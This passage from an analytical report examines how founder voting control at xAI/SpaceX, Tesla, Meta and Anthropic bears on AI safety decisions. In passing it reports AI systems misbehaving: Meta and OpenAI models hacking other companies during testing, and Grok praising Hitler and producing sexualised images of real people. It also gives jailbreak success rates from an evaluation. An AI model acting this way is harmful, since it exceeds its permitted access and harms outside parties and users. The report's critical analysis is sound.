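The warning at General Motors was lost before it reached top executives, whereas Zuckerberg quickly received a detailed warning at Instagram and rejected it. A founder with secure control could have ordered the General Motors repairs promptly if the warning had reached him. But better internal reporting will not help once such a founder has heard a warning and rejected it.

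Dispersed investors did not correct the decisions at General Motors or Uber in time either. Both companies' boards had the authority to intervene but did not use it before people died. The advantage of ordinary shares therefore went unused in these cases, although it could be valuable where directors are well informed and willing to act.

Outside authorities could overrule even Zuckerberg, but only after years of investigation and once many users had been affected. The August 2026 settlement may shorten that process. It gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and the right to take concerns directly to the state attorneys general, so a warning about teenage users can now reach someone able to act on it even if Zuckerberg is unconvinced.

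## Elon Musk's statements on AI risk and his conduct at xAI

Elon Musk has said since 2014 that AI could be catastrophic, and since 2023 he has controlled an AI developer, xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026. If a founder's alarm and secure voting control together make a company cautious even when caution hurts its business, there should be signs of it at xAI.

### From the first warnings to a new competitor

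In October 2014 Musk said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. A few months later he gave the nonprofit Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, partly because he feared that Google would otherwise control the technology. He gave it tens of millions of dollars. These gifts are good evidence that he took the danger seriously, though they came from his own fortune rather than from his companies.

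In 2017, OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company to raise more money. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with most of the equity and initial control of the board, though he said others would soon dilute his control. Two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected in an email that later became public through litigation. They feared the plan could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

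In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Musk did not break the letter's terms, because the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4. But a new competitor was likely to add to the race the letter was meant to slow. Musk said in July 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build it well.

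In 2024 Musk estimated the chance that AI would end humanity at 10% to 20%, and in February 2025 he said about 20%. A founder who believes the risk is that high need not conclude that he should stop, because the estimate covers AI as a whole and his decision should depend on how much his own company raises or lowers the risk. If he thinks others will build dangerous AI whatever he does, he can be very frightened and still want to build faster.

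### Promises about safety

xAI began as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, without announcing it, at a time when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. The status was a weak restraint, since outsiders generally can't enforce a benefit corporation's duties. Still, it was a restraint that xAI had chosen for itself, and it lasted little more than a year.

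In May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Each company was to state the level of risk at which it would hold back a model. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline, and it covered just future models. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that date, and published one on 20 August 2025, six weeks after releasing Grok 4, its most powerful model yet.

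xAI's final framework contained measurable limits, which outsiders can check more easily than general principles. But some of the limits were undemanding. One allowed xAI to release a model that gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a particular test. xAI also wrote the limits and could change them.

### Grok's failures and a dismissed engineer

On 8 July 2025 Grok, which answers users on Musk's social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The company apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users. It released Grok 4, its most important product of the year, on 9 July without noticeable delay.

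An early xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, claiming it dismissed him for raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, Kim says he repeatedly warned executives that releasing Grok without proper safeguards "virtually guaranteed" unlawful conduct and could help people make weapons of mass destruction. He was due to present his findings to colleagues in September 2025, but says his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, dismissed him before he could.

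Kim's lawsuit portrays Musk as more cautious than his deputy, Ba. It alleges that Ba ignored Musk's orders to set up proper safety processes and said he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. Ba also allegedly tried to misrepresent figures for a coding model to avoid an audit required by European rules, until Musk intervened. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had commented on the allegations when Financial Express reported them.

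If Kim is right, a founder used his authority to stop at least one reckless decision. But Musk had also ordered safety processes without making sure anyone created them. The engineer who complained lost his job, while Ba stayed until February 2026. At Instagram, Zuckerberg heard his staff's warning and rejected it, whereas Kim's warnings seem to have got no further than one level below Musk, where Musk's voting power made no difference.

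Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, left in August 2025 to invest in AI safety research and start-ups, and most of the other co-founders had left by the time SpaceX went public. The AI commentator thezvi wrote in February 2026, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, that xAI's former safety team had left too. Musk responded to such criticism by saying that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI.

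Musk has a point about powerless safety teams, since a group that can only write reports will not stop a release. But if safety is everyone's job, no particular person may be responsible for objecting. This happened at General Motors, where committees passed the ignition fault from one to another for years. Musk could have given a safety team the power to block a release, and no shareholder could have prevented him.

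### Sexualised images and the New York subpoena

Around the start of 2026, X users used Grok to edit photographs of real women and children to make them appear undressed or in sexual poses. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers, and in mid-January it said it would block such edits of real people. By then, regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok.

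Baltimore then sued X and xAI in March under consumer protection rules, and a group of teenagers sued xAI in California, according to Expansión. The restrictions are weak evidence of caution, because xAI probably gave up very little by adopting them, and it did so only under pressure from governments.

In October the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI. Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify. SpaceX did not attend despite a subpoena, but wrote that it wanted to work with the city, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Two days after the council said it would go to court, SpaceX agreed to testify, TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reports.

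SpaceX's head of government affairs testified by video on 16 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, called the company's account of its safety measures "not credible". She said she had confirmed within seconds that Grok could produce sexualised images using her face, nine months after xAI had promised to block them. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* reports that Kim had told the council the company considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. The company's representative would not discuss Kim's dismissal.

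The subpoena showed that a public authority could make SpaceX answer questions when its shareholders had almost no way to do so. It was not a finding that SpaceX had broken any law. Founder control doesn't explain the company's absence, since Meta and Google also have controlling founders and both sent executives. The council was also considering ten bills on AI, including one on outside checks of AI models, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*.

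### Who can remove Musk at SpaceX

Before SpaceX listed in June 2026, Musk had 85.1% of the votes. He held 12.3% of the one-vote Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, put his share of the votes after the listing at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares available to them. Selling $75 billion of stock to the public therefore reduced his share of the votes by less than three percentage points.

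SpaceX's Class B holders, voting separately, elect just over half of the directors. Only they can remove Musk from the board or dismiss him as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls their vote, so even a unanimous board could not dismiss him without his consent. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this arrangement "not common", since boards usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

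Musk could also keep this protection after selling about 93% of his Class B shares, if the other holders kept theirs. He holds about 93.6% of the Class B shares, and other people hold about 6.4%. The shares he sold would normally become Class A shares, so he would need to keep only slightly more than the others' 6.4% to hold most of the remaining Class B stock.

By the prospectus's figures, he would then need about 380 million Class B shares, roughly 3% of the company's stock, to keep choosing most of the directors and to prevent anyone else from dismissing him. With that stake, he would no longer have a majority of the total vote. Musk is not now the kind of small-stake controller Bebchuk and Kastiel warn about, but SpaceX's rules would allow him to become one.

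Other shareholders have few ways to object. Suing the directors or submitting a shareholder proposal requires a 3% stake, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. Anyone making a proposal must also have held the shares for six months and seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have only about 18% of the votes, so anyone who wanted a vote on Grok's safety would have to ask Musk for his support.

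The June prospectus also changed the arbitration terms that the pension funds had objected to in May. Disputes now go first to a Texas business court, and to arbitration if that court lacks jurisdiction. Shareholders still cannot sue as a group or ask for a jury.

SpaceX needs outside money. It lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had $29.1 billion of debt at the end of March. Lenders and new investors could in principle demand changes, as Uber's investors did in 2017, but they would have to care more about safety than the buyers of SpaceX's shares appeared to.

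### Tesla and the robot army

In January 2024, when Musk held about 13% of Tesla, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he preferred to build such products elsewhere, according to Axios' *Elon Musk threatens to pursue AI on his own without more control*. He had already founded xAI, which made the threat credible.

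Musk's stated wish at Tesla fits the fourth part of the stewardship test, that somebody should be able to correct the person in charge. At SpaceX, however, he chose to be impossible to dismiss. The most likely explanation is that he had more bargaining power there. As Axios notes, Tesla could not introduce shares with extra votes once it was listed, whereas SpaceX could set its terms before selling shares to the public. He may also trust himself more with rockets than with robots, but that would not explain why he should have this protection at SpaceX, which now owns his main AI laboratory.

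In July 2025 Musk gave another reason for wanting votes at Tesla, saying he feared that activist shareholders could easily remove him (Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk wants more control of Tesla*). Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, and that October he told investors, "I just don't feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted." He called the advisory firms ISS and Glass Lewis, which opposed his new pay award, "corporate terrorists". He again said that giving him a mid-20s percentage of the votes would still let shareholders dismiss him if he went insane (Fore, 2025, *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package*).

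The safety concern is real, because whoever commanded a million capable robots would have dangerous power, and a change of leadership could give that power to someone careless. But Musk's argument assumes that he is safer than anyone who might replace him, and shareholders need to be able to reconsider that judgement. A reckless founder could make the same argument. Tesla could reduce the danger by limiting what any chief executive can order the robots to do, but Musk's proposal was to give himself more votes.

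### Pay tied to market value

Tesla's shareholders approved Musk's pay award in November 2025. It could be worth $1 trillion and raise his stake in the company to nearly 29%. According to IBTimes UK's *Experts Call Elon Musk's 'Enormous Robot Army' a Total Distraction*, the award has 12 parts, and each requires Tesla to reach a market value, from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, and meet an operational goal, such as delivering a million robots.

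Each part of Musk's award is about 1% of Tesla's stock, so the first part would be worth around $20 billion, before deductions, if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. A safety delay that left Tesla just short of that value would cost Musk the first part and reduce the value of the shares he already owns. If he expected Tesla to reach the target later, the delay would cost him less.

SpaceX has given Musk a similar incentive by granting him about 1.3 billion restricted shares, some of which depend on market-value targets and on building data centres in space with 100 terawatts of capacity. This gives him a personal financial reason to expand computing power as fast as he can, which may conflict with caution about how people use it.

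### The merger talks

A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would end the arrangement Musk said he wanted at Tesla. By Barclays' estimate, he would have 56% of the votes in the combined company, so other shareholders could no longer dismiss him, whatever he did with the robots. If SpaceX bought Tesla, a clause in his pay award would also let him earn shares by reaching the market-value targets alone, without delivering the robots. Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert at the University of Delaware, called the pay package "a distraction from the real story, which is complete control", IBTimes UK reports.

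As of early December 2026, SpaceX and Tesla had not agreed to merge. Musk said in October that a merger would be a good idea and that both boards had formed committees of independent directors to consider one. Robyn Denholm, who leads Tesla's committee, told shareholders on 3 December that it had "not yet reached agreement" and could not guarantee that it would, according to The Business Times. Mint relayed a CNBC report of "heated negotiations" aimed at a deal before Christmas. The companies had also discussed waiting until early 2027, according to *SpaceX, Tesla merger talks progress, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

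Musk says he is staying out of the talks because of his conflict of interest, but SpaceX says any deal would need his approval as its controlling shareholder. Tesla's investors have more power over a deal than SpaceX's, because holders of a majority of all Tesla's shares must agree. For people worried about AI risk, that vote may be the last chance to ensure that Musk can still be removed at one of his two largest companies, though most investors will probably think mainly about the price.

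### The case for a safety-minded entrant

Musk defends xAI by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for someone who fears it to build it than to leave it to others. He made a version of this argument in August 2026 to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI programming tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that humans will not be able to control AI, so his company must build technology that controls it automatically before its rivals do, according to Știrile ProTV's *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială*. Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială* reports that he also planned to amass more computing power than any competitor.

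The earlier example of the unilateralist's curse helps test the argument. Suppose four developers can each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. A fifth, more careful developer then arrives, with only a 5% chance of making that error.

| What the careful entrant does | Chance that somebody releases the model |
|---|---|
| Never enters | 59% |
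| Enters, and the others do not change | 61% |
| Enters and drives one of the others out | 51% |
| Enters, and the others become more careful (15% error each) | 50% |
| Enters, and the others rush (25% error each) | 70% |

Even a very careful new AI developer makes a dangerous release slightly more likely if nothing else changes, because one more company can now make that mistake. Its entry reduces the risk only if it displaces a less careful developer, makes the others more careful, or produces some protection that also works against their models.

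xAI doesn't seem to have done any of these. Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok was well behind its competitors and that Anthropic was leading, so xAI had not displaced the leaders. Its late framework and its conduct over the images gave rivals no higher standard to match. A system that could safely control other companies' AI would be enormously valuable, but a developer that is behind can reach it first only by moving faster than everyone else. If it succeeded, it would also give great power to a company whose chief executive nobody else can remove.

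Musk had tried to create a safer competitor before xAI. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was meant to be the safety-minded alternative to Google, but it became one of the fastest AI developers in the world, and Musk later sued it for betraying its purpose. His main complaint is that OpenAI's leaders abandoned the mission. That is a good reason to want binding rules for whoever runs such a company, but Musk removed the binding rule that xAI started with.

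A better defence of Musk is that an alarmed founder can use his position to support rules for everyone. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The bill would also have applied to xAI, so Musk's support went against the company's narrow interest. The governor vetoed it the following month.

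### Whether alarm has cost his companies anything

Musk's most recent statement of concern came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and Musk replied, "Dario is right." Headlines such as *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) presented this as support from a major rival. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic had, but Musk's reply included no commitment from his company. President Trump soon rejected the idea of a slowdown, and Grech observed on 17 September that neither Altman nor Musk had defended it since.

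A slowdown might have helped Musk, since limits on the leading developers would give Grok time to catch up. But slower development could also reduce demand for computing power, which SpaceX rents to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. That is $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. His endorsement therefore wasn't obviously self-serving, but it also didn't require him to give anything up.

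No public record shows Musk delaying an xAI model, refusing a contract or limiting its computing power because he feared a catastrophe. His gifts to safety research came before xAI existed, the California bill never became law, and governments forced the image restrictions. His alleged intervention over the European audit comes closest, but it concerned a legal requirement, and Kim doesn't say whether the company lost anything as a result.

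Musk may have made sacrifices for safety that he did not publicise, since companies rarely announce that they decided not to build a model. But he has had a strong reason to announce such a decision, because critics have accused xAI of recklessness since at least July 2025. Shareholders could not have dismissed him for holding back a model, so he cannot blame their impatience. The main obstacle to restraint seems to have been his belief that others would build dangerous AI anyway, which his voting power at SpaceX does not change.

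## Mark Zuckerberg's authority over AI risk at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta, as Musk does at SpaceX, but he has never shared Musk's alarm about AI. In 2017 he called doomsday predictions irresponsible, and he now says the greater danger is that a few companies or governments will control the technology. He could hold back a model without fear of dismissal if he believed it was dangerous.

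### Who approves a release

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* formally gives the decision to release a model to two of Zuckerberg's subordinates, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Staff first test a new model without its safeguards, and the two officials then rate the danger as critical, high, or at most moderate. If the rating is high or critical, staff must add safeguards that reduce the remaining danger to moderate or lower before release. After a final review, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" approves the release, asks for more tests or demands stronger safeguards. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment, so the director probably can't release a model alone.

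Meta announced this version in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. It is clearer about responsibility than an earlier version, which referred only to "senior decision-makers". But the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, works for Zuckerberg, who recruited him in 2025. Zuckerberg could overrule or replace Wang if Wang refused to release a model, as most chief executives could. Zuckerberg could also stop the release of a model he thought too dangerous, even if Wang wanted to release it and whatever it cost shareholders.

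Employees who think Meta is breaking the framework have few people to turn to. Meta is still developing a procedure that will let them report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The reports will go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the director, so a complaint about a release may reach the people who approved it. The framework gives the board only general oversight of compliance.

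Meta followed this process for Muse Spark 1.1, which it released in July 2026. According to the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached the high risk rating for chemical and biological weapons before staff added safeguards, and Meta could not rule out that rating for cyberattacks. The company then judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model. In one test of attempts to trick the model into answering forbidden requests, 0.5% succeeded, down from 25.2% for the previous version. Outside testers carried out some of the attacks, but Meta made the final judgement itself and did not name the person responsible in the report's governance section.

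### What the board and shareholders can do

In August 2026 Zuckerberg gave the board a more specific role. A new independent board committee will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases meet them, according to the newsletter Sources. Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how companies develop superintelligence (AI that surpasses human ability), according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*.

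Founders with a voting majority rarely limit themselves in this way, and a well-informed committee could catch mistakes that Wang's team missed. But approving general criteria is a weaker power than stopping a particular release, and an audit after the release may come too late. Zuckerberg also decides who sits on the board. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he named as directors John Elkann and Dana White, head of the martial-arts business UFC.

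A regulator can make such a committee harder to undermine. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to create a privacy committee whose members Zuckerberg could not dismiss alone, and required him to certify personally that the company was complying. He created the AI committee voluntarily, so Meta can presumably change the committee's powers. Meta's safety framework has somewhat firmer legal support, because a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow one. However, fines are capped at $1 million per violation, and Meta can rewrite the framework.

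Outside shareholders can complain, sue or sell their shares, and complaints occasionally have some effect. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost more than half their value that year, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by a fifth and limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. About two weeks later Zuckerberg followed the advice on costs and dismissed 11,000 employees, about 13% of the workforce. But he kept funding virtual reality, which he believed in, and that division lost about $16 billion in 2023.

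### From doomsday talk to open models

During a live broadcast in July 2017, someone asked Zuckerberg about Musk's AI warnings. He said people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were negative and "pretty irresponsible", because AI would save lives by preventing car crashes and improving medical diagnosis. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg made a fuller safety argument for releasing Meta's Llama models openly. Meta had been publishing the models' weights, the values a model learns in training, so anyone could download, run and modify the models. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them for faults, and because large institutions with good AI could restrain smaller bad actors. He also wrote that Meta's business, unlike its rivals', did not depend on selling access to models.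 Time quoted a critic who saw the letter as part of a trend of technology leaders "refusing to take responsibility for damages" their AI might cause.

Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he acknowledged in a letter about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" that Meta might need to be careful about which models it opened (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). This was not a complete reversal, since he had said in 2024 that Meta would keep a model closed if opening it became irresponsible. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) describes how Meta turned to closed models it could charge for after Llama disappointed the industry. Because closing the models served both safety and revenue, the change is weak evidence that Zuckerberg would give up revenue for safety.

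In the summer of 2026 Zuckerberg moved back towards openness. He argued in a July newspaper article that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He repeated the point on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. That day Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

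In the essay, Zuckerberg called for fewer obstacles to American models. He wrote that any policy that slowed their release "even by a month" could help foreign competitors (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). He opposed a voluntary, fixed 30-day government review and suggested that companies share models with the government during training. He also defended distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers (Chan and Ortutay, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, 2026). Meta would benefit from distillation because it has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

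Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power is reasonable, and some people who distrust Meta share it. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that open models help people defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking. But Platformer objected that the essay treats safety as a question of who has power over AI, when recent incidents suggest that developers may not be able to control it. Wider access to a system does not help if nobody can control it.

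Open models also weaken the safeguards that Meta relies on under its own framework. Muse Spark 1.1 received its lower rating partly because it refused dangerous requests and Meta could watch for persistent misuse. People who download a model's weights can run it where Meta can't see them, and can often train it to stop refusing. If, for example, 10,000 people download a model and each independently has a one in 10,000 chance of using it to cause serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Meta could lower the risk by removing dangerous abilities before releasing the weights, but it can't recall the copies if it misses something.

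Founder control does not seem to explain Meta's decision to release the weights of some of its models. OpenAI, whose chief executive has no voting majority, also released the weights of two models in August 2025, after delaying the release for extra safety tests. Zuckerberg's control would matter more if he decided to release a model that his staff or investors considered too dangerous, because they could not overrule him.

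The essay also contains a good argument against founder control. Zuckerberg wrote that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence", and that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity had not led to safe outcomes. Critics of dual-class shares make a similar argument about companies. His new committee suggests that he partly accepts this argument, but he did not offer to give up any votes.

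### Whether the market rewards safety

In September, Zuckerberg replied on X to Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down together. He argued that the companies already had good reasons to be careful. He said users would reject AI systems that act on their behalf but don't do what they ask, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind", as Asianet Newsable quoted him. Alignment here means making AI act as people intend. He added that companies also face "significant liability" if their models cause harm.

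Zuckerberg concluded that each laboratory could set its own pace without waiting for the others. Later that month he told NBC News that a company that found a problem should take whatever time it needed, and that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). He also complained that much of the debate was "filled with doom".

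The argument about users applies to failures they notice and dislike. People will stop using an agent that books the wrong flight or reveals their emails. But someone planning a cyberattack wants an obedient agent, and the victims don't choose it. Users also can't easily detect a model that behaves well in ordinary use and fails only in rare circumstances.

Liability gives little protection against a catastrophe that costs more than the company could pay. Even for ordinary harm, the penalty can be small for a large company. Meta's child-safety settlement of up to $18 billion is at most about 1.2% of the company's value of around $1.5 trillion.

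If each company sets its own pace, a careful company can slow down at once, without an agreement that might break competition law. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, had warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that ask for exemptions from that law, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*. But the most optimistic company can also go ahead while the others wait, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

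Zuckerberg's argument that safety is usually profitable also weakens the case for his own control. If he is right, ordinary investors should want safety too, and a hired chief executive could provide it without fear of dismissal. Shareholders would be an obstacle only where safety was unprofitable, which he thinks is rare.

Zuckerberg offered one specific safeguard, which was that Meta was using the "significant majority" of its computing power to serve people. He said this was safer than racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little human help. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he suggested that other laboratories could make the same commitment. Wang called the race towards recursive self-improvement one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models.

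A promise about what share of computing power will serve people does not limit the total amount used for AI self-improvement. Suppose Meta has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to serve people, leaving 40 for self-improvement research. If the total grows to 300 units and the share for people rises to 80%, research still gets 60 units, 50% more than before. According to Sources, Zuckerberg assumed in his August essay that every competitive laboratory would have to put substantial computing power into self-improvement or fall behind. His solution was to build so much capacity that most of it could still serve people. Outsiders also can't check how Meta divides its computing power.

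### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg's best evidence that companies can restrain themselves is Meta's Muse agent, which can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and, with the user's approval, make purchases. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, running on what the company described as a secure virtual machine. A week later, Zuckerberg said Meta had held it back for several months to make it safer. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe*).

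The delay probably put Meta at some disadvantage, since rivals were selling agents too. But Zuckerberg described it as the right thing "for people and for us". An agent with access to users' email and money could have caused thefts, lawsuits and a loss of trust within days of its launch. Waiting was therefore in Meta's own interest, and a hired chief executive would have had nearly the same reason to do it.

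Microsoft made a similar decision without a controlling founder. In June 2024 it postponed Recall, a feature that regularly saves screenshots, after security researchers warned that hackers could steal them. Recall reached the general public in April 2025, ten months late, and shareholders did not force Microsoft to hurry. The Muse delay is therefore weak evidence that a company needs a controlling founder to protect it from impatient investors. It would be stronger evidence if Meta had published what the delay cost, or if the main danger had been to people outside the company.

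Zuckerberg's decision to delay a consumer agent by several months seems at odds with his view that a policy delaying American models by even a month could be dangerous. He may think that a consumer agent matters less to competition with China than the underlying models do. Still, he accepted the longer delay when he chose it himself and objected to a much shorter one that the government would set.

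### Chatbots and teenagers

Meta's chatbots are better evidence of how Zuckerberg treats a warning he disagrees with. In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal rules for the chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages. One passage allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passage an error and removed it after Reuters asked about it.

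Reuters, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for moving too cautiously on chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. It did not report that he had approved that passage.

Documents that New Mexico filed in its case against Meta, made public in January 2026, connect Zuckerberg more closely to the company's decisions about chatbots and minors. Reuters reported that child-safety staff had objected in early 2024 to romantic companions that could involve minors, and that Zuckerberg, according to a meeting summary, wanted looser rules than staff had proposed. An employee wrote that colleagues had asked for parental controls, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, saying it was Zuckerberg's decision. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively and said they showed that Zuckerberg wanted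 to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. That month the company announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its chatbot characters while it built new controls.

If the messages are accurate, Zuckerberg rejected his own specialists' advice on protecting young people, as he had with Instagram's filters, and again they had no independent board to appeal to. Any chief executive would have had the same commercial motive, because rivals were attracting young users with similar products.

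Other shareholders probably would not have stopped Zuckerberg. At Meta's 2026 meeting, after the rules had become public, a proposal on data protection and AI chatbots won only about a fifth of the votes that were not his. Some shareholders may have disliked its wording more than its aim, but the vote gives little sign that they would have insisted on stricter rules in 2024.

### The hacking incident and outside checks

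Days before Zuckerberg's August essay, the public learned that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta or anyone else thought they could control something far more capable. By then, AI models had hacked companies at least three times, according to Chan and Ortutay.

The incident alone is weak evidence about founder control. OpenAI's models had also broken into another company during tests, and no founder controls OpenAI's votes. There is also no public evidence that Zuckerberg set the conditions of Meta's test or ignored a warning about them. Neither he nor his shareholders would have wanted the accident, which exposed Meta to legal claims and brought no commercial gain.

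In his essay responding to the accident, Zuckerberg proposed the new board committee, which may help prevent another one, but he also argued against slowing releases. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others were discussing. He may well have written most of the essay before the news broke, but he took the same position in his posts and interviews in September.

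Meta has also been slower than its rivals to accept outside checks. In June 2026 it was the only large American developer that had not agreed to voluntary federal testing of its models, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'den Meta'ya yapay zeka baskısı iddiası*, which cited a New York Times report. A year earlier it had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed.

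Zuckerberg's position had apparently softened by September, when he called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice". But evaluators that a company chooses are less independent than a government agency. Google's founders also control its votes, and Google accepted both the federal tests and the European code. Meta's refusals therefore seem to come from the views of Zuckerberg or his executives rather than from founder control itself, although his voting power makes those views harder to change.

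### Spending on AI

Shareholders have objected most visibly to Zuckerberg's spending decisions. Griffin and Wagner report that a single data centre in Louisiana may eventually cost more than $250 billion, and Meta cut 8,000 jobs in 2026 as it turned towards AI. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was being too slow to build superintelligence.

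A hired chief executive might have struggled to speak so calmly about losing that much of shareholders' money. Without Zuckerberg's votes, investors might have demanded a smaller budget, as Gerstner did in 2022, though Microsoft's spending suggests they would not have demanded a very small one. If founder control made any difference here, it probably let Meta build faster than its other owners would have chosen.

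## Anthropic's founder share and trust

Anthropic argues that its founders should stay in charge because AI is so dangerous. Its prospectus calls the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But a separate trust chooses most of the directors, so the founders do not control the board the way Zuckerberg and Musk control theirs.

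Anthropic priced the shares in its stock market listing at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day. On 20 November it announced that the sale had closed, with buyers taking 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the November version of its prospectus, describes the structure, which has five classes of share, as "novel".

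| Class | Main holders | Votes on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% | None |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None, but it elects four of the seven directors | None |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | Yes |
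| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None, but it votes on a few special matters | None |

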